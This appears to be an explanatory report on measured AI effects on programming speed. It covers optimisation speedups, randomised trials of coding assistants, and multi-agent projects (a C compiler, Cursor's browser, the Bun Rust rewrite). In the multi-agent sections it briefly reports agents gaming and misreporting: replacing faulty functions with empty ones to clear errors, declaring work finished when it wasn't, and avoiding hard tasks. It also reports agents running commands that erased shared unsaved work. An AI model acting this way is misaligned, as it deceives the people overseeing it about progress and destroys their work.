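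FastCode (2024), a set of slides from this teaching, gives the running time after each rewrite, and *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) gives the same figures.

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5 |
| Compiler's optimisation settings | 54.6 | 3.3 |
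| Loops spread over many processor cores | 3.04 | 18 |
| Matrices split into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 |
| Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Vector instructions by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 |

The first two gains come from the choice of language. Standard Python works through the program one instruction at a time as it runs, while a C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand. Reordering the loops doesn't change the arithmetic, but it lets the program read numbers that are next to each other in memory, which the processor can fetch together. Splitting the matrices into blocks also speeds up memory access, because a small block fits in the processor's fast local memory, where the program can reuse it. Vector instructions carry out the same operation on several numbers at once.

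No single step makes the program more than 18 times as fast, but the gains multiply. The last version is about 53,000 times as fast as the first, which cuts the calculation from nearly six hours to 0.39 seconds.

This gain looks larger than it would be in practice because it is measured from plain Python. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) warns that plain Python is completely unsuited to this problem and gives very exaggerated results. A working programmer would call a ready-made library instead. Intel's library does the job in 0.41 seconds, so the whole series of rewrites would have given that programmer a gain of 5%.

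### Neglected code and tuned code

Both results follow from the same limit. If a program takes time T and the machine needs at least F to do the work, no rewrite can speed it up by more than a factor of T/F. The last version in the table ran at 42% of the machine's peak speed, which puts F at about 0.16 seconds. The Python program could therefore be sped up by a factor of at most about 130,000, and Intel's library by at most 2.5. An algorithm that needed less arithmetic would lower F, but such algorithms are much harder to find than a better order for the loops.

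Programmers neglect the speed of their code for good reasons. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) lists properties that often matter more, such as correctness and ease of maintenance, and explains that programmers trade speed for them. Until about 2004, they could also count on faster chips to make up for the lost speed (MIT, 2022). A cheap AI programmer changes this trade-off because it could tune code that was never worth a week of a person's time. But tuned code is usually harder to read, which matters as long as people have to check it.

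Large gains on mature software tend to come from many changes. Gu and colleagues report that V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, became 20 times as fast through work on several layers, while one new compiler contributed 5–10%. Reaching a factor of 20 would take about 30 to 60 improvements of that size. An AI that worked through that many improvements without getting bored could be valuable even if a good engineer would have thought of every one.

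Anthropic measures this kind of work by giving each new model code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

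Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold gain as a real-world speed-up in training, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The comparison between models is sounder, since they all began with the same code. The comparison with people is fair only for a working day. A researcher with a month might get far beyond a fourfold gain, because the factor of 53,000 on matrices came from rewrites that people already knew how to do. The multiples also exaggerate the practical difference. A fourfold gain cuts a 52-hour run to 13 hours, saving 39 hours, while a 52-fold gain cuts it to one hour, saving only 12 more.

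Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve takes a similar approach to code that companies use. Language models propose changes to a program, the system runs and scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), its uses include scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits, and speeding up matrix multiplication and compiler-generated code. Where engineers have worked on such code for years, T is already close to F, so gains of a few per cent are more likely than gains of 50 times, though even a few per cent can be worth a great deal in a large data centre.

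Both systems need a score that a computer can calculate. Running time is easy to score, but it is much harder to score how pleasant an order page is to use. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes how specialists spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions.

### Fewer faults

Ordinary business software may have more room to improve in reliability than in speed. *Coding Intelligence Asymptotics* suggests that with unlimited developer time, customers could ask for a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. Such proofs are already possible, but they take so much skilled labour that few projects can afford them. Cheap programming could make them common, which would eliminate whole classes of bugs.

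A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what people wanted. Suppose the date filter lost orders placed just before midnight because its specification used the warehouse's time zone, while the support staff had the customer's in mind. A flawless programmer could have proved that the program met this specification and still delivered the same bug.

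## Measured effects of AI on the time it takes to write code

Anthropic could only estimate how much time Claude saved on its crashing jobs, because nobody also did the work without Claude. Most claims about time saved have this weakness. A randomised trial avoids it by choosing at random who may use AI, or for which tasks. The two groups then differ on average only in their access to AI, so any large difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

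In such trials, the effect of AI has ranged from cutting the time by more than half to lengthening it by a fifth. The trials used different tools, people and tasks, and they didn't all measure the same thing. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants, of which a typical study used five.

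### Early trials of code completion

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 to write a toy web server, a program that reads a request for a page and returns the page or an error. They gave 45 of the programmers, chosen at random, GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested lines and whole functions as the programmer typed. A server counted as finished when it passed twelve automated tests, which the programmers could see in advance. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took, which made them 2.3 times as fast.

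Only 35 people in each group finished, so the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 21% to 89% less time, or a speed-up of 1.3 to 9 times. The task also suited the tool because it was small, self-contained and much like code that the model had probably seen in training. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so participants had no reason to do more than pass the tests. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

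*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a later trial at Google in which developers did a set task modelled on company work. Those with AI were about 21% faster.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their normal jobs. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each offered Copilot to some randomly chosen developers before others. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

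Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those invited had signed up after two weeks, and two reminders the following February raised the share to 42.5%. The 26% therefore applies to people who took up Copilot because their company offered it. Such a figure is the difference in output between the two groups divided by the difference in the share of each group that used the tool. If 40% of the invited group use Copilot, nobody in the other group does, and the invited group completes 10% more pull requests, the users must have completed about 25% more.

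The estimates for the three companies were 27%, 18% and 54%, and only Microsoft's 27% was clearly different from zero. Developers there had been completing 0.86 pull requests a week, so the gain was about one extra pull request every four weeks. Accenture abandoned another trial after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. Including that trial, with some assumptions about who had used Copilot, lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

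These company trials did not measure how long a given task took. Cui and colleagues argue that the size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company because each company has its own conventions. But a developer with an AI assistant might still divide the same work into more pull requests, which would raise the count without the work being done any faster.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

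For the METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) wanted real tasks and a measure that developers couldn't raise without getting more done. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average.

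Each developer listed bug fixes and features that the project needed, divided them into tasks of at most two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Because the task was set before the toss, writing longer code or opening an extra pull request didn't count as a gain. The developers did the work, submitted it for the project's usual review, made any corrections and reported the total time. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

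The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is a speed-up factor of 0.84. The raw average was 34% longer with AI, but the developers' own forecasts indicated that random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The 19% figure corrects for this.

The slowdown is surprising because the developers could choose not to use AI even when it was allowed. If they had always known when AI would save time and used it only then, it wouldn't have slowed them down on average. So they must often have misjudged how much it would help, or accepted a slower pace for some other reason. Some did say that working with AI took less effort.

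In screen recordings, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when they used AI. They spent more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output, and were idle slightly more. Waiting took 4% of the time, and reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9%. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept.

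Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the unreliability of the AI, and its lack of access to unwritten knowledge about each project. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew more about, possibly because an expert already knows which lines to change and spends longer explaining the change than making it. But the trial was too small to test the explanations separately, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of them.

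Inexperience with the tool does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. A stronger limitation is that the study tested experts working on code they knew well. A developer starting a small project, or working on unfamiliar code, has much less of a knowledge advantage over the AI. Becker and colleagues expected that AI could speed up such work considerably, and that better AI might soon speed up experts on their own code too.

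### Why developers misjudge the gain

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, which overestimated the saving by 39 percentage points. Outside experts' forecasts were further off than the developers', with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38%.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about how AI would affect those times. AI's effect is harder to judge because a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and has to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

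The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' trial instead underestimated their gain. Those with Copilot estimated an average productivity gain of 35%, but they had worked more than twice as fast as those without it. The programmers without Copilot gave the same average estimate after watching a one-minute demonstration. One trial found a 2.3-fold speed-up and the other a slowdown, but participants in both estimated a gain of about a quarter to a third. Such estimates may reflect what people expect of AI more than its actual effect on their speed.

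### The second METR trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were spreading among developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they did not trust them. The trial covered 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and 143 codebases. Ten developers came from the original trial. The other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

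AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). The trials' results are easier to compare as speed-ups, though the figure for the three companies measures throughput and the others measure time per task.

| Trial | Speed-up | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers writing a web server, 2022 | 2.26 | 1.27 to 9.1 |
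| Pull requests at three companies, 2022–23 | 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.46 |
| Developers' own tasks, early 2025 | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Own tasks, late 2025, returning developers | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Own tasks, late 2025, new developers | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Taken at face value, both late-2025 results are compatible with no effect. But the trial compares work with AI to work without it, and by then it was hard to find developers willing to work without AI. METR believes this made the gains look too small.

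The problem began with recruitment. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and more and more developers refused. One participant compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. The developers who refused were mostly those who expected AI to help them most. If they were right, those who remained gained less than average from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

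Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each, on which AI saves 10%, and two tasks that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 18.4 with it, a cut of 67%. If she withholds the two long tasks from the trial, the measured cut is only 10%. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that selection seems to have affected only a minority of tasks, but in this example two of the ten tasks account for nearly all of the gain.

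Developers left other tasks unfinished after they had been randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the measured average time without AI was too short.

Agents also made "time spent" harder to define. A developer might instruct an agent for ten minutes, work on something else for forty while it runs, and check the result for another ten. The task took an hour from start to finish but only twenty minutes of her attention. If she reports the hour, the trial misses most of the time saved. METR's participants found it hard to say which figure was right, and some ran several agents at once.

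METR concludes that the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. It calls its data only very weak evidence for how much faster. The improvement is believable, because the returning developers' result moved from a clear slowdown to a probable gain even though most of the known errors made AI look less helpful. The size of the gain is unknown, and correcting for selection would require guessing the speedup that the trial was meant to measure.

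### What the survey adds

METR's survey of technical workers, which found a median speed-up of threefold and a smaller gain in value, avoided this problem with refusals because nobody had to give up AI to take part. However, its results are respondents' own estimates. When asked about the gain in value at different dates, using the same wording for each, the median respondent gave a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

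The 1.3 speed-up is close to what developers in the first METR trial believed they were getting that same spring, when AI was actually slowing them down. The survey's respondents reported a threefold speed-up, which means 67% less time. If they also overestimated the time saved by 39 percentage points, the real saving would be 28%, or a speed-up of 1.4. This calculation shows how much of the reported gain an error of that size could remove. It isn't an estimate of the true speed-up, because there is no good reason to think that the error stays the same from one group or year to another.

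METR found other reasons to doubt the answers. Two questions about value should have given about the same result, because respondents were estimating a fraction in one and its inverse in the other, but the results differed. METR's own employees reported the lowest gains of any group. They may have known about the earlier errors and corrected or overcorrected for them, or they may have had different work.

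METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described work that METR doubted agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value. The remaining two had written too little for METR to judge their claims.

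Some evidence points the other way. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which suggests that people feel they benefit substantially from them. But nobody had to pay, and an employee's willingness to pay is a poor measure of gains that mostly go to the employer.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Even if everyone answered accurately, the gains in speed and value would differ, because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks cheap. METR distinguishes three measures of "uplift", its word for the factor by which AI raises productivity. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster a person could do the tasks she chose before she had AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the tasks she now chooses would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much more her work is worth, after she has rearranged her time. METR argues that

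uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose the online shop's developer spends a 40-hour week on bug fixes and new filters, and AI makes bug fixes 1.25 times as fast and filters 5 times as fast. If the value of her work is √(fixes × filters), each kind of work is worth more when there is more of the other. She then does best by spending half her time on each, however long each fix or filter takes.

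| | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Number a week without AI | Number a week with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 2 | 1.6 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Filters | 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 25 |

Her old week of 10 fixes and 5 filters would take 10 × 1.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 20 hours with AI, so the uplift on old tasks is 40/20 = 2. Her new week of 12.5 fixes and 25 filters would have taken 12.5 × 2 + 25 × 4 = 125 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 125/40 = 3.1. The value of her week rises by a factor of 2.5, from √50 to √312.5.

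The ordering follows because she chose both weeks. With AI, she could do her old week's work twice, doubling its value. She chose a different mix, so the new week must be worth at least twice as much as the old one. Without AI, the new week's work would have taken 125 hours, so 40 hours would have produced 32% of its value. She preferred her old week, so it must have been worth at least that much, and the new week is worth at most 3.1 times as much as the old one.

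The three measures would be the same if AI sped up both kinds of work equally, and they diverge as the gains become more uneven. In one METR example, one task becomes five times as fast and the other doesn't change, which gives uplifts of 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the ordering under some conditions. One is that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. That fails if the shop has little use for so many fixes and filters, and the gain in value can then be lower than either of the other measures. Another condition is that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly. The first METR trial showed that this assumption can be badly wrong, and METR accepts that such errors could reverse the ordering.

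The gap can be extreme for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", luxuries that people take on only because AI has made them quick. Either Cunningham or Whitfill (they don't say which) started building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one on the first attempt. Each app would have taken him months without AI, so the time saved on these tasks is very large. But he had hardly built any such apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

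A few such tasks are enough to produce the survey's threefold speed-up. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI saves no time on the rest of the week's work, the uplift on new tasks is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9.

This helps reconcile the survey's two results. People asked how much faster they work probably think of the tasks they do now, so their answers give the uplift on new tasks. METR had expected an even larger gap between speed and value.

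The distinction between old and new tasks also affects the correction to the second METR trial. The two 20-hour tasks that the developer withheld should count towards the uplift on old tasks only if she would have done them without AI. If she would not have, including them would bring the measured saving closer to the uplift on new tasks and could overstate the gain in value. The tasks in METR's trials probably fall somewhere between old and new, because the developers chose them knowing that they might or might not be able to use AI.

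### What newer designs can measure

METR has considered several ways to deal with the refusals. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade heavy users of AI to take part. Randomly assigning each person to use AI for all tasks or none would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. Assigning set tasks would prevent participants from choosing which tasks to include, but would again raise the question of whether the tasks resemble real work.

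Another option is to study records of work that people have already done with agents. METR (2026) took a month of Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and used the messages they typed to estimate how long they had worked. Nobody has to give up AI for such a study, but the time the work would have taken without AI must again be estimated. People also chose which tasks to give to an agent, so the result is closest to the uplift on new tasks. Larger observational studies, such as Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which covers 718 companies, can compare output before and after adoption but don't time the same task with and without AI.

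In *(Im)Paired Programming*, a trial from July 2026, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about how their own code worked, which timing a single task would not have shown.

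Then all the students had to add features using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent no longer did much better than the others, although they started from more complete code. After adjusting for that head start, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent users did worse. Some of the time an agent saves may therefore be lost when someone has to change the code without it. This matters less if developers always have an agent at hand.

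The trial doesn't measure how much time AI saves overall, because every student had some AI. The students did a small exercise with GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, so the size of either effect could be quite different for professionals using current agents.

In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a much larger trial in August 2026. They assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services company to work without AI, with a small Claude model, or with a choice of models that included stronger ones, and expected about 5,000 to attend. Participants had two sessions of three and a half hours, each with seven programming tasks from an internal application whose code had never been online. Hidden tests scored their code. The registration describes the design and hypotheses but contains no results.

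The design addresses several of the problems METR had. The company removed everyone's AI tools without announcing it, and participants learned which group they were in only when they logged in, so being assigned to the group without AI couldn't lead anyone to stay away. They also couldn't choose which tasks to submit. The researchers planned to have the AI models attempt every task alone as well, which would show how much the people add.

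This trial measures the amount of work done in a fixed time, which can't be converted directly into a speed-up per task. If people with strong AI finish everything early, their scores reach the maximum and the trial doesn't measure the rest of the gain. The researchers also removed the tasks that the best model solved at its first attempt, where AI would probably have saved the most time.

Bennett and colleagues also varied how participants received the requirements. In one session they got formal specifications, and in the other, transcripts of interviews in which a non-technical colleague explained what they needed. Both versions contained everything necessary to pass the tests. The researchers predicted that AI would help less with the interviews, where the developer first had to work out what the colleague wanted.

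## Many agents working at once

Most of the trials measured what one developer gained from one AI assistant. But a company can also copy an AI programmer, which it can't do with a person. If one agent does a competent developer's work, the company can start fifty in the morning and stop them in the evening. How much sooner fifty agents finish than one depends on how much of the work they can do at the same time.

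### What copying can't shorten

Some tasks can't start until others have finished. Let W be the total hours of work in a project, n the number of agents, and C the length in hours of the longest chain of tasks in which each needs the result of the one before. The agents can do at most n hours of work in an hour, and no number of them can shorten the chain, so

elapsed time ≥ the larger of W/n and C

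Suppose a project has 1,000 hours of work, including a 40-hour chain of tasks that must be done in order. Fifty agents would need at least 40 hours to finish it, even though dividing the work perfectly would give each agent only 20 hours. They could therefore finish at most 25 times faster than one agent, and in the best case 25 agents would finish just as soon.

There is also a limit on how badly things can go, as long as idle agents take up any task that is ready and coordination costs nothing. When an agent has nothing to do, the others must already be working on every task that is ready, including the next step of the longest remaining chain. That can't go on for more than C hours in total, and the rest of the time all n agents are busy. So

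elapsed time ≤ C + (W − C)/n

| Agents | Shortest possible time (hours) | Longest (hours) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 232 | 4.3 to 5 |
| 25 | 40 | 78 | 12.8 to 25 |
| 50 | 40 | 59 | 16.9 to 25 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 41 | 24.4 to 25 |

If the chain is the 4% of the work that has to run in sequence, Amdahl's law gives the longest time. Faster agents finish the chain sooner, so if each of the fifty worked ten times as fast as a developer, the project could take as little as 4 hours.

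Adding agents raises throughput more easily than it shortens a single job. Fifty agents would barely speed up the date filter, because nearly all of its three hours of writing consists of steps that must be done in order. But the shop has forty other requests on its list, most of them independent of one another, and forty agents could write them all in one morning.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from the people who already know the project, someone has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to talk to. If everyone talks to everyone else, n people form n(n−1)/2 pairs, or 10 pairs for five people and 1,225 for fifty.

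Suppose everyone spends half an hour a week with each colleague. In a team of 40, that takes 19.5 hours of each person's 40-hour week, so the team gets about as much done as 20 people who never have to talk. Beyond 41 people, each newcomer lowers the total, and a team of 80 would do the work of one person.

Training is less of a burden with agents than with people, because no experienced colleague has to stop work to explain the code. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project at Anthropic in which every agent started each session with no knowledge of the code and spent significant time finding its way around. He had the agents keep notes and progress files for later sessions, though reading the notes costs money each time.

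Agents also don't all need to talk to each other. If each one reports only to the agent that gave it its task, n agents have n − 1 links, so 2,000 agents have 1,999 links instead of nearly 2 million. Human organisations use hierarchies for the same reason.

However, any two agents can still make conflicting changes to the code. If a codebase has 1,000 files and each change touches five of them at random, any two changes have a 2.5% chance of touching the same file. Ten simultaneous changes make 45 pairs and about one overlap, while a hundred make 4,950 pairs and over 120 overlaps. If two changes alter the same lines, the result is a merge conflict, which someone has to resolve. Changes to different lines can also clash. One agent might redefine "date" as the day of dispatch while another writes a report that assumes it is the day of payment, and the two changes would merge without a warning.

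Carlini found that merge conflicts were frequent but says Claude could usually resolve them. Dividing the work among agents was harder, and this part of Brooks's law applies fully to them.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

In a project he published in February 2026, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. They had no internet access and no agent in charge. Each chose its own next task and claimed it by adding a file to a shared folder. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three processor families, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

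At first the work was easy to divide, because hundreds of separate tests were failing and each agent could take a different one. But the Linux kernel is one huge program that either runs or doesn't. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no better than one.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established C compiler. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. The agents could then look for different bugs in different files at the same time. This shortened the chain of steps, which adding more agents would not have done.

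The compiler relies on GCC for a small part of the code that starts Linux on PCs, because its own version came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisations off. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic tests but still couldn't get Claude to remove all the faults he wanted fixed.

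He does not estimate how long people would have taken, but says that $20,000 is a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler Clang, reviewed the code. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed but concluded that AI automates implementation and so makes design more important.

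### Two thousand agents and a browser

Cursor, which makes the code editor used in METR's first trial, ran a much larger experiment using a web browser as the test project. Lin, the engineer who ran it, reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 that hundreds of agents had worked for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. Lin later told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that the number of agents running at once peaked at about 2,000, with about 300 on each machine.

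The experiment is most useful for showing which ways of organising agents failed, as Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. He first let agents with equal roles coordinate through a shared file, which each agent had to lock while editing to keep the others from changing it. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents got only as much done as one to three. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Next, Lin put one agent in charge of planning, handing out tasks, reviewing and merging. It had too much to do, and at times it stopped starting other agents or declared the work finished when it wasn't.

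In the final design, planning agents divide the project into parts and pass large parts to further planners. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code, then reports to the planner that assigned it. Most changes caused no merge conflict, because the planners gave out work that didn't overlap. Lin had also tried having a single agent check and merge everything, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so he removed it.

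Lin also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, one small mistake could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. Without the rule, the agents made about 1,000 commits an hour at their peak, and Lin says the number of errors stayed small and steady. The average rate was far lower, since the project had about 30,000 commits in total, or fewer than 180 an hour even if they were all made in that one week.

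A programmer who blogs as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser two days after Cursor announced it. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the build stopped with 34 errors and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. This would be expected if Lin published the code without the final clean-up he later recommended before a release. A week after the criticism, he showed Willison the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly and without JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. An agent had switched JavaScript off because the browser's support for it was unfinished. The agents had also used existing libraries for work that a browser built "from scratch" should arguably do itself, including some of the page layout.

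Then one experienced person, embedding-shapes, built a basic browser by guiding a single agent. The work took three days, compared with a week for Cursor's run, and produced 20,000 lines, about an eightieth of what Cursor's agents wrote. Willison (2026) tried the browser on his own site and reported in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that everything was in the right place except for one missing image. The two projects are not equivalent, because Cursor's browser attempted more and Lin was mainly studying how to organise agents. But the comparison is a good reason not to use lines or commits to measure what a large group of agents has achieved.

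### Bun in eleven days

Among large projects, the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, shows the greatest speedup over its maker's estimate of how long people would have taken. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to free memory themselves. Forgetting to do so, or doing it twice, had caused many of Bun's memory leaks and crashes. Rust, the language Bun was translated into, prevents most such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that translating the 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they couldn't have improved anything else, and says they would never have done it that way.

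Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its Claude Fable 5 model. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, agents began on all 1,448. Within about two minutes they were undoing one another's work, because they shared a copy of the code and some ran commands that set aside or erased every unsaved change in it. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four copies of the code, 16 to each. For every change, one agent wrote the code, two looked for faults and a fourth made corrections. He ran about 50 such workflows, watching their output and changing their instructions when something went wrong.

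According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents took about two days to translate all of Bun's code into Rust. The new code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided among themselves by section of the code. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty function with an empty one, until Sumner changed their instructions. On the first full run of the automated tests, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 still did. All tests passed on all six platforms on 14 May 2026, and Sumner merged the new version 11 days after starting. The agents spent most of those 11 days getting the code to work, in stages that each depended on the one before.

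If Sumner's estimate of a year is right, finishing in eleven days was a 33-fold speed-up in elapsed time. But the stable version, *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. If a handwritten version had also needed 14 weeks between merge and release, the speed-up to release would be a little over fourfold. Some users got the new code sooner, because Anthropic included it in Claude Code from 17 June.

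The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Spread over three engineer-years, that is $55,000 a year, less than a company would usually pay an engineer with that knowledge. The $165,000 doesn't include Sumner's time or the work after the merge.

The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a check written in Zig also added a file to a list. Rust leaves the equivalent check out of released versions, so the program stopped adding the file for users but still added it when developers tested it. By Sumner's count, the new version also fixes 128 old bugs. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, tested the new version on two faults that had affected its service and found that it handled both.

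Critics have also questioned the cost. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a discussion on a forum for Zig programmers, one participant argued that the money spent so far hadn't produced a proper rewrite, because the result was still Zig code in Rust form and making it good Rust would cost more. Sumner partly agrees. He chose a literal translation so that his team would recognise the code, and about 4% of it is in blocks where Rust's safety checks don't fully apply. He expects that share to fall as the team reworks the code.

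### What the projects shared

| | C compiler | Browser | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at peak | 16 | about 2,000 | about 64 |
| Time | 2 weeks | about a week for the longest run | 11 days to merge |
| Cost | just under $20,000 | not published | about $165,000 |
| Maker's estimate for people | none | months for a team | 3 engineers for a year |
| Checked against | GCC and test suites | web standards and reference images | the old program and its tests |

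All the figures come from employees of companies that sell AI models or coding agents, and they chose which projects to write about. But the code for the compiler and the browser is public, and other people have tested the browser and Bun.

Each project had a fixed target (C, the web standards or the old version of Bun), and agents could check their progress without asking anyone. Bun's test suite makes nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux alone. Because the tests are written in neither Zig nor Rust, they worked unchanged on the new version. Such checks also let many agents work at once, since each failing test is a separate task with a clear end.

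The projects with the best checks produced the most usable software. Bun went into service, the compiler works but can't yet replace an ordinary one, and the browser was a demonstration. But the models also improved between January and May, and a browser is a bigger job than a translation, so the checks may not be the main reason for the difference.

Sumner hardly had to consult anyone, because he had created Bun and could settle the main questions himself, such as whether to translate everything at once. Vague instructions waste more work when hundreds of agents follow them. Lin told his agents to implement the web's specifications, and they went deep into obscure features that few sites use. An early version of his browser also had a structure that couldn't be extended into a full browser, which he blames on his original instructions.

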